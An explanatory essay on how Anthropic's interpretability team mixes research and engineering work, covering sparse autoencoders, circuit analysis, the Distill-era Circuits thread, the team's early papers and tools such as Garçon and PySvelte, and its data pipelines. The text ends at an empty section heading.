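# Researchers and engineers on Anthropic's interpretability team: how the roles were mixed, and with what results

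## What does the team do, and what does it mean to say its roles are blurred?

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude family of language models. Its Interpretability team studies how such models compute their answers, work that Anthropic describes as a foundation for AI safety. Since December 2021 the team has published papers, informal notes and descriptions of its software on its website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The team says that it does not divide its work between scientists who have the ideas and engineers who build the systems, as machine-learning laboratories are usually thought to do.

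The team practises mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by reverse-engineering the computation inside it. A network learns its parameters from data, so its developers do not know in advance how it will solve a problem, and its method can be strange. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect. The paper describes reverse engineering as three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals.

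### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a series of layers that do arithmetic on it. The numbers the model computes internally as it processes an input are called activations. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a very small language model with one layer of 512 artificial neurons, so they had 512 activations to explain for each token, one per neuron.

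Trying to interpret neurons individually mostly fails. One neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues therefore looked for features. A feature is a direction in the activations that corresponds to something a person can recognise. A direction here means a combination of neurons in fixed proportions.

One of the features they found tracks Arabic script. Arabic text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When they set the feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters, so the feature affected the output and was not just a pattern in the data. No single neuron tracked Arabic in the same way, and the closest match responded to a mix of non-English languages.

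That neuron also illustrates superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A passage is seldom in both Arabic and Korean, so features for the two languages can share neurons without much confusion. Superposition is still a hypothesis, but Bricken and colleagues finished the project more confident in some version of it. They were also persuaded that their earlier picture, with features spaced roughly evenly apart, had left out something important.

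### A sparse autoencoder in miniature

If features overlap, somebody has to pull them apart. Dictionary learning is a family of methods that describe activations as sums of a few items drawn from a large learned list of features. The team does it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of the first. It approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

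Here b is a fixed bias, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on this particular token. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes the strengths from x and sets any negative ones to zero. The second half, the decoder, adds up the directions. Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity small, averaged over the data:

squared error of the approximation + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

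The multiplier λ sets the size of the penalty for using features. The directions all have length one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

An invented example illustrates what the penalty does. Suppose the model has two neurons and the dictionary has three features, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and the bias is (0.5, 0.5). A token produces the activation x = (3.5, 4.6). The autoencoder could approximate x as (3.5, 4.5) using only the third feature at strength 5, or it could reproduce x exactly using the first two features at strengths 3 and 4.1.

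| Description | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Total if λ = 0.1 | Total if λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third feature only | 0.01 | 5 | 0.51 | 0.015 |
| First and second features | 0 | 7.1 | 0.71 | 0.0071 |

With the higher penalty, training results in the single feature and a small error. With the lower penalty, it results in the exact description, and the third feature, which might have been the meaningful one, disappears. This seemingly technical setting therefore determines which features anyone can see.

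The real dictionaries ran from 512 features to 131,072, and Bricken and colleagues trained them on 8 billion activation vectors. They had hoped to judge whether an autoencoder was working by a single number, but found no satisfactory one. They relied instead on several rough guides, reading through features by hand, counting how often features fired, and measuring the reconstruction error. They also used toy models, very small networks built so that one phenomenon can be studied completely, because they knew the right answer for those beforehand. This matters for roles because a person tuning the training code who cannot also read the features has no good way of knowing whether a change helped.

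Sparse autoencoders are still in use. The team reported work on variants of them in its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026.

### Circuits and attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the team's approach as first finding features, then working out how they interact. A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out an identifiable step of computation. In one of their examples, a small model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each strengthen a feature for producing that word's first letter in the right place, and these letter features strengthen a feature for producing "DAG".

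An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model's answer was Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas strengthen features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote Austin. The graph also shows a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the graph, they suppressed the Texas features in the model and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model's answer changed to Sacramento.

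Lindsey and colleagues computed these diagrams on a more readable stand-in for the model, built with a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. The stand-in may use different mechanisms from the original, so the diagrams need to be read with care. They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even after automatic pruning, a diagram often has hundreds of nodes, so someone has to use a good deal of judgement to label the features, sort them into groups and decide which paths matter. They do this in an interactive display that they or a colleague had to build.

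### The usual division of labour, and the team's claim

Many laboratories have separate job titles for research and engineering. Chip Huyen writes in *Research scientist vs. research engineer* that a research scientist comes up with original ideas and a research engineer sets up and runs the experiments for them. Typically only the scientist needs a doctorate or first-author papers at leading conferences. In an interpretability project organised this way, a scientist would propose that a model plans its rhymes ahead, an engineer would collect the activations and train the dictionary, and the scientist would interpret the results.

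Huyen adds that on some teams the two jobs do not differ, and attributes the separate titles mostly to bureaucracy. The usual split is therefore a weak baseline, since a laboratory can depart from it without doing anything unusual.

In *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (June 2024), Anthropic's interpretability team calls research and engineering "inseparable". Members often switch between the two, scaling the existing system further so they can launch a new experiment, then returning to the research. The team says it works in this order because many research ideas fail, so it does not build much infrastructure for an idea until the idea shows signs of success.

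"Inseparable" could mean that progress in the research depends on progress in the engineering, which almost anyone training large networks would accept. It could also mean that the same people do both, which is a much stronger and more interesting claim. The remark about switching supports the stronger reading, though it is qualified by "often". Other parts of the post support the weaker one. The team had 18 members at the time and wanted at least five senior engineers and two managers, and it wrote of "our engineers" as a recognisable group. A team can want more specialists of a certain kind while everyone does some of everything, but there is some tension between the two.

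Anthropic wrote the post to recruit engineers, who may well worry about ending up as support staff for other people's research. Such readers would want to hear the word "inseparable." It may still be accurate, but on its own it is weak evidence of how the team works.

### Three things that "blurred" can mean

The plainest meaning of blurred roles is shared tasks, where the same person writes the code, runs the experiment and decides what the result means. This meaning is the closest to the 2024 post. The split between tasks can be uneven, as when someone trains dictionaries for eleven months and interprets features for one.

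Shared titles and hiring standards are a different matter, since they concern how the company classifies people and whom it hires. Anthropic's *Join the team making AI safe*, a careers page for the whole company, gave research and engineering hires the same title, "Member of Technical Staff", and said that the old boundary between the fields had "dissolved". But it also described candidates' experience of engineering and research as "strongly bimodal" and said that the company had adapted its interviews to this. A newer version, Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, still says that engineers do lots of research and researchers do lots of engineering, but it omits the line about a single title. The interpretability team itself advertises under two titles, in *Research Scientist, Interpretability* and *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, and has more recently sought someone for a new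 infrastructure effort.

Another way roles can be blurred is through shared credit. This depends on whether the people who build the tools appear as authors, how high they are listed, and whether the paper marks them as core contributors, meaning authors who did a central share of the work. According to both versions of the careers page, engineers are authors on all of Anthropic's papers and often first authors.

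None of these kinds of blurring guarantees the others. Two people with the same title can spend the year on different work. An engineer can earn a core contributor's mark for a data pipeline without interpreting a feature, and a scientist who writes a lot of code may have passed an interview that no engineer took. Evidence for one kind of blurring should therefore not be treated as evidence for another, even when a single sentence on a careers page combines them.

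### What counts as evidence, and how it can mislead

Most of the evidence comes from the team itself. Its posts contain details that no outsider could supply, but the team chose which episodes to tell, sometimes in order to recruit. Its informal research notes are less polished, and Anthropic asks readers to treat them as a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, not as finished papers. Job advertisements are good evidence of what the company asks for in candidates, but poor evidence of what employees do each day.

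The contribution statements in papers are more useful, because they list which author did what and because colleagues who know the facts will read them. They don't show how much time each task took, though. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the other authors add that it is hard to convey how much work Bricken and Templeton put into algorithms and settings. The paper also thanks colleagues, too numerous to name, whose infrastructure made the project possible, so a count of authors will miss some of the engineering. Bylines don't give job titles either, so a reader who wants to check how often engineers are listed first would have to find out elsewhere who the engineers are.

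A paper's list of who did what may make the work look more neatly divided than it was. *Curve Circuits* (2021), for example, is part of an earlier series of articles on image-recognition networks, on which the team's later research builds. Its contribution statement opens with a warning that it is hard to separate contributions between papers in the series.

Interviews, including the roundtable video that went with the 2024 post, can include details missing from formal documents, such as false starts or disagreements. But the speakers are mostly current employees, often speaking publicly for the company, and they reconstruct events after the fact.

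Outsiders have examined the team's findings much more closely than its working practice. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic whom the team had invited to comment on *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a different small model. He reported that the core results seemed to replicate, though more than half of his features belonged to a cluster that was very rarely active and that he could not interpret. His replication is good evidence about the method, but it doesn't show whether mixing roles helped or hindered the Anthropic team. Nor does the long list of unsolved problems compiled by Sharkey and colleagues, who are not all outsiders, since they include Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic.

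No independent study of how the team works has been found, though one may exist. *The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026) is the closest, a position paper arguing that research and engineering jobs have converged at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. If that is right, the interpretability team is more an example of an industry-wide change than an exception. But Piskala relied on job descriptions and company statements and did not observe any team. The paper's evidence on Anthropic is the careers page already discussed, including the line about a single title, which is missing from the newer version.

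## How did engineers and researchers come to share the work?

Engineers and researchers were sharing interpretability work before Anthropic was founded. From March 2020 to April 2021, a group based mostly at OpenAI published the Circuits thread, a series of short articles including *Curve Circuits*, in the online journal Distill. Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability team at the time, later led Anthropic's first interpretability paper.

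The thread was mainly about InceptionV1, a network with about 10,000 neurons that classifies photographs. It proposed studying the network neuron by neuron, since 10,000 seemed few enough for a group to manage. The group organised the work in an open Slack channel, where newcomers could ask for a small project and anyone could suggest an article. People who had already written articles decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements. In mid-2020 Olah counted more than 300 members in the channel but only about 20 active participants.

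### Who did what at Distill

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the thread, credits people separately for writing, research and infrastructure. The contribution note in *Curve Circuits*, published ten months later, adds a heading for interface design. Together the two notes give a fair picture of the work of six members of the group. A dash in the table means only that neither note mentions the task.

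| Person | Analysed neurons | Built tools or infrastructure | Designed figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | yes | yes | yes |
| Nick Cammarata | yes | yes | yes |
| Ludwig Schubert | yes | yes | – |
| Gabriel Goh | yes | – | – |
| Shan Carter | – | yes | yes |
| Michael Petrov | – | yes | – |

Half of them both did analysis and built tools. Cammarata did the most varied work. He characterised the curve-detecting neurons in detail, designed many of the figures and wrote the code that let readers reproduce them. Carter and Petrov look more like conventional engineers.

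People changed roles from one article to the next, even though the contribution notes still listed infrastructure as a separate kind of work. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists Petrov as first author of *Weight Banding* (2021), an article about a striped pattern in the last layer of common vision models. Schubert ran the distributed computing behind many of the curve experiments and was first author of *High-Low Frequency Detectors*. Chelsea Voss helped edit *Curve Circuits* and was first author of *Visualizing Weights*.

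### Why the figures drew in programmers and designers

Part of the explanation is that the pictures were research tools before they were illustrations. For example, when two neurons in successive layers both respond to curves of the same orientation, the connection between them is a small grid of weights. Drawn as an image, the grid shows a curve of positive weights surrounded by small negative or zero ones. *Zoom In* infers from this that the later neuron detects short pieces of curve lying along a longer one. Somebody reading the same weights as a column of numbers could easily miss the curve.

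Olah prototyped many of these diagrams while investigating early neurons for himself, and Cammarata then extended them for publication, so the person drawing the figure was often already doing the analysis.

General tools made some of this inspection routine. Lucid, an open-source library, generated images that strongly activated a chosen neuron. OpenAI's Microscope website displayed such images for the neurons of several well-known vision models, so a researcher could look up a neuron without writing a program.

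An interactive article needs more than that, because each figure is a small program that somebody has to design, write and debug. In a conventional paper, this work might have received only a brief mention in the acknowledgements. *Curve Circuits* lists interface design first in its contribution note, ahead of conceptual contributions, and includes Carter, who helped design the figure connecting the families of early neurons, as an author.

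The authors also had a scientific argument for taking pictures seriously. In *Zoom In* they compare their position with that of early microscopists, and write that the microscope languished for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published his drawings in *Micrographia*. The comparison is flattering and a striking picture can mislead, but they also proposed a test, which is that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited.

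*Curve Circuits* describes a related check. Olah wrote artificial curve neurons by hand, using only the ideas the group had drawn from the weights, and Cammarata expanded the work. The artificial neurons responded to curves much as the learned ones did. This check required programming the interpretation, which is a good reason to mix research and engineering roles.

### From a journal to the team's own website

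By the end of 2021 *Distill* was on hiatus. Anthropic explains on the front page of the *Transformer Circuits Thread* that the team would previously have submitted its articles to *Distill*. The team wanted to keep publishing interactive articles, which it thought especially useful for interpretability, so it made its own website. It followed the example of David Ha, a researcher who made websites for individual projects such as *World Models*.

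Because the team ran its own site, it had to do a journal's production work, but it could also publish its engineering work there. The site opened in December 2021 with a paper, exercises, some rough videos, and descriptions of two pieces of software: Garçon, for reading and altering the internals of large models, and PySvelte, for making interactive diagrams. The team gave up having an independent editor, and partly made up for this by inviting outside researchers to comment on papers and publish their attempts at replication.

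It is hard to say how directly the working habits passed from one group to the other. Of the nine people *Distill* lists as participants in the thread, only Olah also co-wrote Anthropic's first interpretability paper, which has 25 authors. He may have brought the habits with him, but his new colleagues might have arrived at them anyway, since the problem still required people to build instruments and use them, and there were very few people to do either.

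### The first four papers at Anthropic

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, moved from images to language. They studied transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, in a stripped-down form with at most two layers. These models contained only attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. With a single layer, the whole model can be multiplied out into a sum:

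T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

W_E turns each token into a vector, and W_U turns a vector into scores for the next token. The first term uses only the current token, and can learn, for example, that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Each remaining term belongs to one attention head h. A^h determines which earlier tokens the head reads, and the part in brackets determines how reading them changes the prediction. The symbol ⊗ separates movement between positions, on its left, from changes to each token's vector, on its right.

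A person can study each attention head's contribution separately. The authors add that running a model this way would be "horribly inefficient". Efficient code and readable mathematics describe the same computation differently, so somebody who knew the code well still had to work out how to break the computation into parts.

In two-layer models they found induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text contains [A][B] and later [A] again, a head in the first layer has marked B as following A. The induction head, in the second layer, uses that mark to locate B and raises the probability that B comes next. One-layer models do not develop induction heads, because the second step depends on the first.

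Olah led the project, drafted the paper and discovered induction heads. Nelson Elhage is the first author and the only one marked as a core contributor to both research and infrastructure. He created Garçon with help from colleagues and trained the special attention-only models. He also found evidence that some neurons delete information that earlier layers have written, and this informed the paper's description of the model's layers as sharing a communication channel. Catherine Olsson characterised dozens of neurons and attention heads. She and Elhage built an internal website where users could edit text and watch the activations change. The authors describe this website as very important to their thinking, although they do not present it in the paper.

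The paper also has a good example of an error that was mathematical and a software bug at once. To measure how strongly attention heads feed into each other, the team needed the size of a product of matrices, specifically its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For speed, its library changed the order of multiplication. This is allowed for the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, but not for the Frobenius norm. As an invented example, take

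A = [0 1; 0 0] and B = [1 0; 0 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows. AB contains only zeros, so its norm is 0, while BA has a norm of 1. Both have a trace of 0. The bug affected one diagram and hid some of the connections between heads. In the corrected version, two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The programmer's mistake was about linear algebra, and a reader of the diagram had no easy way of seeing it.

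In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) asked whether induction heads account for much of in-context learning, a model's ability to adapt to text earlier in its input. Olah had noticed a bump in the training curve of a two-layer model and connected it with in-context learning. The team then found that induction heads form at about the same time as the bump. Olsson did most of the work, including many experiments that the paper leaves out, and Olah mentored her.

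This was a larger engineering job, with nearly 2,500 saved versions of models to measure. The team measured twelve small models at 200 points each during training, and six full-scale models at 14 or 15 points each. At each point they recorded the model's errors on 10,000 passages of 512 tokens. They also removed attention heads one at a time to see what changed, but only in the small models, because doing this in the full-scale models would have taken too much computing. The evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning is therefore more direct for small models than for large ones.

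Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an outside nonprofit laboratory, checked part of the result by replacing the attention patterns in two-layer models with idealised versions. For the head that looks at the previous token, the ideal pattern recovered 99% of the performance lost when he removed the head. For the induction head, a simple rule recovered about 65%, and a slightly richer one recovered another 10%. The basic mechanism therefore held up well, though the simple description missed something.

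In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues tried to make a model easier to understand by replacing its usual activation function, which determines how strongly a neuron responds, with one that suppresses small values relative to large ones. In randomised, blinded tests, a larger share of neurons then seemed to correspond to a recognisable concept, with little loss of performance. However, they also found signs that other features survived in the small activations, which a later step in the network scaled up again. The benefit fell sharply at around 50 billion parameters.

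The experiment depended on engineering, because there were no new neurons to study until someone trained the altered models. Elhage implemented and trained them and built most of the software for exploring them. He, Tristan Hume and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assessed the neurons quantitatively. Olah explored features at several model sizes, and Olah and Amodei drafted the paper and managed the project. Amodei's involvement in assessing neurons suggests a very small organisation as much as a deliberate policy on roles.

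The last of the four, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), returned to very small networks, which had to pass many features through fewer dimensions. Superposition appeared when the features were rarely active together, and the networks were small enough for the team to understand it completely. The byline marks Elhage, Hume, Olsson, Nicholas Schiefer and Martin Wattenberg as core research contributors. It no longer marks core infrastructure contributors separately, which is consistent with the small size of the models.

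### Did people from software lead the conceptual work?

Elhage's work is the best evidence that engineers and researchers shared the work. He wrote the software that the team's early research relied on, and he is first author of three of these four papers, including the two most theoretical. Hume worked on the tools and the neuron ratings for *Softmax Linear Units*, and three months later was second author of *Toy Models of Superposition*. Olsson helped build the internal website and then did most of the work on induction heads.

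The word "led" needs some care when applied to *A Mathematical Framework*. Elhage is listed first, but Olah ran the project and supplied its founding ideas. According to the contribution statement, the framework grew out of a year of conversations between Elhage, Olsson, Olah and Neel Nanda, whose contributions were impossible to separate. It is safer to say that someone who built the software was also a main source of the ideas.

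The papers also list authors' affiliations but not their earlier careers, so they don't show whether Elhage, Olsson and Hume had previously trained or worked as software engineers. In 2024 Anthropic listed software engineering among the team members' backgrounds, alongside neuroscience, mathematics, biology, physics and data visualisation, but didn't say who had which background. The early papers do show people writing infrastructure and developing theory in the same months.

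Nanda had come by a more academic route. Introducing him in an interview, the podcast host Daniel Filan says that Nanda took a degree at Cambridge and did several research internships before joining Anthropic to work with Olah. Nanda later replicated some of the team's results with sparse autoencoders as an outside researcher. He also recorded *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* after leaving, and in it he called the paper a team effort by everyone at Anthropic, especially Olah, Elhage and Olsson. He was describing his own paper, but he no longer had a job at Anthropic to protect, and his account agrees with the contribution statement he had signed.

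Not everyone moved between roles. *A Mathematical Framework* marks Tom Henighan, Nicholas Joseph and Ben Mann as infrastructure contributors but not as research contributors. Its contribution statement credits all three with helping to build Anthropic's system for training models, and Henighan also with managing the computing cluster. It credits none of them with analysing neurons or attention heads. Roles mixed most in the small group around Olah, which depended on colleagues with more specialised jobs.

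Anthropic wrote in a 2024 recruiting post that *A Mathematical Framework* and *Toy Models of Superposition* had "required relatively little engineering". That is a reasonable description of the experiments in those papers, but it leaves out much of the work behind *A Mathematical Framework*, which reports that experiments on large models informed its ideas and that Garçon was crucial to the analysis. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021, *Garcon*) needed only about 1,000 lines of code to build Garçon because they could use the company's existing systems, including one for training models that most of Anthropic's technical staff had contributed to. The interpretability researchers could write much of their own software partly because other people had already done the larger engineering job.

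## How does shared infrastructure let one person do both jobs?

Shared infrastructure is the code, storage and computing services that a whole group uses, so that no experimenter has to rebuild them. A researcher studying a small model needs very little of it. They can load the model in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results, and use hooks in the PyTorch library to run their own code partway through the model's computation.

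This way of working stops being practical when a model is too large for one computer. The activations a researcher wants to study may be split across several processors on another machine. If the researcher doesn't learn to fetch and reassemble them, a specialist has to, and the work splits into the usual two jobs. Elhage and colleagues built Garçon so that people could keep working from a notebook with any model Anthropic trained, including the largest.

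### Garçon, step by step

The researcher launches a server, a program that keeps the model loaded and responds to requests. They supply a name and the model's location in storage, and Garçon detects the rest, including the number of GPUs (the processors that run large models). They then connect to the server from a notebook or a script. If they launched the server from a notebook, it shuts down after an hour without use, so a forgotten experiment doesn't occupy expensive hardware for long.

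The server runs one process on each GPU. One process receives the researcher's request and passes it to the others. They all carry it out in step, and the receiving process collects the data the researcher asked for. From the notebook this looks like a single model, and the researcher doesn't need to know which machine has which layer.

A forward pass is one run of the model over a text, ending with a score for every possible next token. To see what happens during the run, the researcher writes a short Python function, called a probe function, and attaches it to a probe point, a named location in the model. For example, `layers.4.mlp.post_activation` gives access to the outputs of the neurons in layer 4. When the forward pass reaches that location, the server runs the function on the activations there. The function can save data for later, and it can also return new numbers for the model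 to use in place of its own.

One line of code inside the function saves an activation by copying its numbers to a store on the server. The researcher runs the text through the model and then retrieves the saved activations.

To switch off a neuron, the researcher writes a function that changes its value. Elhage and colleagues give an example that sets neuron 123 in layer 4 to zero for every token, and the later layers compute with the altered values. If the model's predictions change, the neuron mattered for that text. In practice, they say, they might set a neuron to its average value instead. The printed example would not run, because its author called the neuron's number `mlp_idx` in one line and `unit` in another, and researchers who write their own probes have to fix such bugs too.

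The store on the server makes longer experiments possible. To find the ten tokens that most strongly activate each neuron in a layer, a user's probe function can update a running top ten for every neuron as each text goes through the model. If the layer had 10,000 neurons and the model processed a million passages of 500 tokens, the layer would produce 5 trillion activations, or 10 terabytes at two bytes each, but the finished lists would have only 100,000 entries. Elhage and colleagues say that sending the full activations back to the user would make such computations orders of magnitude slower.

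All of this depends on the developers' decision to send the researcher's own code to the server. If they had offered a fixed menu of measurements, somebody would have had to extend it whenever a researcher had a new idea. They also considered recording every activation for later inspection, but rejected it because a large model produces too many. However, they call the interface they chose "somewhat unwieldy", since the user has to create a probe, run the model and fetch the results separately, and they wrote a simpler wrapper for experiments on a single passage. Letting users run any code on a shared server also requires a good deal of trust, which is easier to establish inside one company.

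By December 2021 the team used Garçon, a tool of about 1,000 lines of code, for "essentially all" of its interpretability work, and other teams at Anthropic used it for occasional exploration. Elhage and colleagues cared particularly about the "time to first plot", a term Julia programmers use for the wait between starting work and seeing a first graph. Loading even a medium-sized model onto a GPU can be slow, so the team kept servers running for the models it used most. This helped even when a model would have fitted in an ordinary notebook. Elhage and colleagues give no figures for the time saved, and they were describing their own tool. But their claim about its use is specific, and colleagues among the 25 people in the byline were in a position to dispute it.

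### PySvelte, and the skills a researcher could do without

Researchers get numbers from Garçon, but they still need a way to visualize them. They mostly train and study networks in Python, while the best tools for interactive graphics are web-based. In the documentation for Anthropic's *PySvelte*, the developers call this an "awkward mismatch". Researchers can draw everything in Python and give up a lot of graphical power, or work in both languages and have two sets of tools to keep up with.

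PySvelte makes web visualisations usable from Python. A designer writes a visualisation as a component in Svelte, a framework for building web pages, and saves it in a file such as `Hello.svelte`. Anyone using the library can then call `pysvelte.Hello()` like an ordinary Python function, pass it an array of activations, and see the interactive result in their notebook. PySvelte builds the web page in the background. Another command publishes the visualisation as a lasting page and, by default, can share it on Slack, where colleagues may come across it.

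One stated aim was to let researchers who knew nothing about web technology use visualisations their colleagues had made. A designer could remain a specialist, while a researcher could run the whole experiment, from probe to interactive figure, without asking the designer for help each time. Garçon does something similar for distributed computing. Both tools let one person carry out more of the steps, partly by reducing how much that person has to know.

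### Why one machine stopped being enough

The autoencoders themselves became a problem of scale. A sparse autoencoder has one weight in its encoder and another in its decoder for every pairing of a neuron with a feature. Bricken and colleagues considered a layer of 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times wider, which gives

2 × 10,000 × 1,000,000 = 20 billion parameters.

For comparison, the largest dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity* had 131,072 features for 512 neurons, or about 134 million parameters by the same formula. Assuming four bytes per value, 20 billion parameters work out to 80 gigabytes. Adam, the training method that Bricken and colleagues used, also keeps two running averages for every parameter, which adds another 160 gigabytes, not counting the data. A dictionary of that size has to be divided among several GPUs, and somebody has to decide how. The team discussed this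 challenge in its 2024 roundtable, according to Strad, a recent graduate working in technology who summarised the video on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Besides needing memory, an autoencoder may need to see a large share of the language model's training text, because many features are rare. Bricken and colleagues thought that training the autoencoder could end up more expensive than training the model it was meant to explain. They found this somewhat encouraging because much of their research agenda would now depend on a hard engineering problem, and leading AI companies are good at solving those.

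In April 2024 Anthropic reported that the team had expanded its dictionaries to single-digit millions of features without trouble. The computing required grew with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so doubling both quadrupled it. The team had also become more willing to judge a run by its training loss, the combined penalty for inaccuracy and using too many features. It was generally pleased with any change that consistently reduced the loss by at least 1%.

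That makes dividing the labour easier than it was in 2023, because an engineer can lower the loss without reading any features. But the same update warns that the loss is an imperfect guide to how useful the features are, and that the relationship may not hold at large enough scale, so somebody still had to read the features.

### Shuffling 100 terabytes

Before training an autoencoder, the team has to shuffle its data. Neighbouring tokens in a passage tend to be about the same subject, and an autoencoder trained on them in order could learn patterns that come only from the order. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million passages, took activation vectors from 250 tokens in each, and shuffled them so that every batch drew on many passages.

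Shuffling is easy when the data fits in memory. The standard method goes through the list and swaps each item with a randomly chosen later one (or leaves it where it is). This means jumping around the whole list, which is too slow to be practical when the list is on disks across a data centre. In June 2024 Anthropic described how the team outgrew this method and then a makeshift replacement.

In the makeshift version of the shuffle, the team chose a random order for the data in advance and divided the work among K jobs, each of which produced 1/K of the finished order. The items for each part could be anywhere in the data set, so every job had to read all of it and keep only its own share. This took hours at first and later days. The team says that by the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, it had 100 terabytes of training data and shuffling had become "a major headache".

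The replacement, a multi-pass method, came from a blog post by the trading firm Jane Street, which had faced the same problem with its own data. Each job reads a different portion of the data, shuffles it in memory and distributes it across numbered files. The files numbered 1 from all the jobs together hold the items for the first part of the finished order, but those items still need to be shuffled. If they fit in memory, a single job can do this. Otherwise the team runs another pass on them. The team added this extension to many passes itself.

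Anthropic's example has 100 gigabytes of memory per job, with each job writing a hundred files of 1 gigabyte. With 100 terabytes of data, the passes would go as follows:

1. A thousand jobs read 100 gigabytes each and deal the data into 100 piles of 1 terabyte.
2. Ten jobs work on each of those piles and deal it into 100 smaller piles, so there are now 10,000 piles of 10 gigabytes.
3. Each pile fits in memory, and a job shuffles it and writes the final result.

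Every pass reads the whole data set once. If each job in the full-read method also had 100 gigabytes of memory and had to keep its share of the data there, the team would have needed 1,000 jobs, each reading all 100 terabytes. The table compares the amounts of reading, calculated from these assumptions because Anthropic has not published measurements.

| Data to shuffle | Full-read method | Multi-pass method |
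|---|---|---|
| 100 TB | 1,000 reads, or 100,000 TB | 3 passes, or 300 TB |
| 10 TB | 100 reads, or 1,000 TB | 2 passes, or 20 TB |

The table has a second row because the two published descriptions of the data differ. Anthropic's 2024 post gives 100 billion data points of one kilobyte each at the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*. The paper's appendix lists 10 billion activation vectors, of which training used just over 8 billion. At one kilobyte each, 10 billion vectors would take up 10 terabytes. The multi-pass method reduces reading by a factor of about 330 with the first figure and about 50 with the second. It also writes the data out again on every pass, so the reduction in total traffic is somewhat smaller.

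Followed literally, the method Anthropic describes does not produce a perfectly fair shuffle, because each job deals exactly the same number of cards into every pile, whereas chance would make the numbers slightly uneven. With four cards and two jobs, the first half of the result would always contain one card from each job, although a fair shuffle would put two cards from the same job there a third of the time. This hardly matters for an autoencoder, which only needs well-mixed passages. But the person writing the code has to know what the data is for to see that. A specialist asked only for "a random shuffle" might well have spent a week getting it exactly right.

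The team acknowledges that none of this was new computer science and that better methods and faster implementations certainly exist. It also says it has stopped thinking about shuffling since adopting this method.

### Finding examples for millions of features

Once the autoencoder has trained, the team works out what its features mean by reading examples of text on which each one is active. *Towards Monosemanticity* drew its examples from 100 million tokens, ten from each passage, and showed four tokens on either side for context. With that many tokens, a dictionary of a million features has 100 trillion possible pairings of a feature with a token. The feature's strength is zero in nearly all of them, but the team still has to find the interesting ones.

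Originally, a single job did everything. Anthropic's 2024 post describes its replacement, which first splits the text and the features among many jobs. Each job goes through its own slice of the text and, for each of its features, keeps the K tokens with the strongest activations and 10 × K random tokens on which the feature was active. The team has already stored the language model's activations, so the jobs don't have to rerun the model.

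The next set of jobs splits the work by feature and merges the lists from all the slices. No top example is lost, because a token among the K strongest in the whole data set is also among the K strongest in its own slice, and the earlier job kept those.

A reader also needs to know how strongly the feature responded to the surrounding words. At first, each job handled a group of features and loaded the activations around their examples. But those examples were scattered at random through the data, and there was no easy way to read only the required parts. So the team added a pass that, like the shuffle, regroups the data before it is used. Each job in this pass reads one slice of the data and writes a separate file for each group of features, containing only the activations needed for that group. A final pass, split by feature, reads those files, computes the strengths and writes the results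 in a form the website can display.

An engineer could easily get some of this pipeline's scientific decisions wrong. If the pipeline kept only the strongest examples, features would look cleaner than they are. The Arabic feature in *Towards Monosemanticity*, for example, responded almost only to Arabic when strongly active, but less exclusively when weakly active. The random tokens give readers a chance to see the messier examples too.

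Reading features also helped the team find bugs. A feature for base64, a scheme for writing binary data as ordinary characters, appeared so reliably in successful training runs that Bricken and colleagues began checking for it when debugging. A person maintaining the training code could look for it in the display and have some idea within minutes whether a run had gone wrong. Because the display required no programming, the team could also ask colleagues elsewhere in Anthropic to help explore the features, at what it called a "Feature Party".

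### When to build something properly

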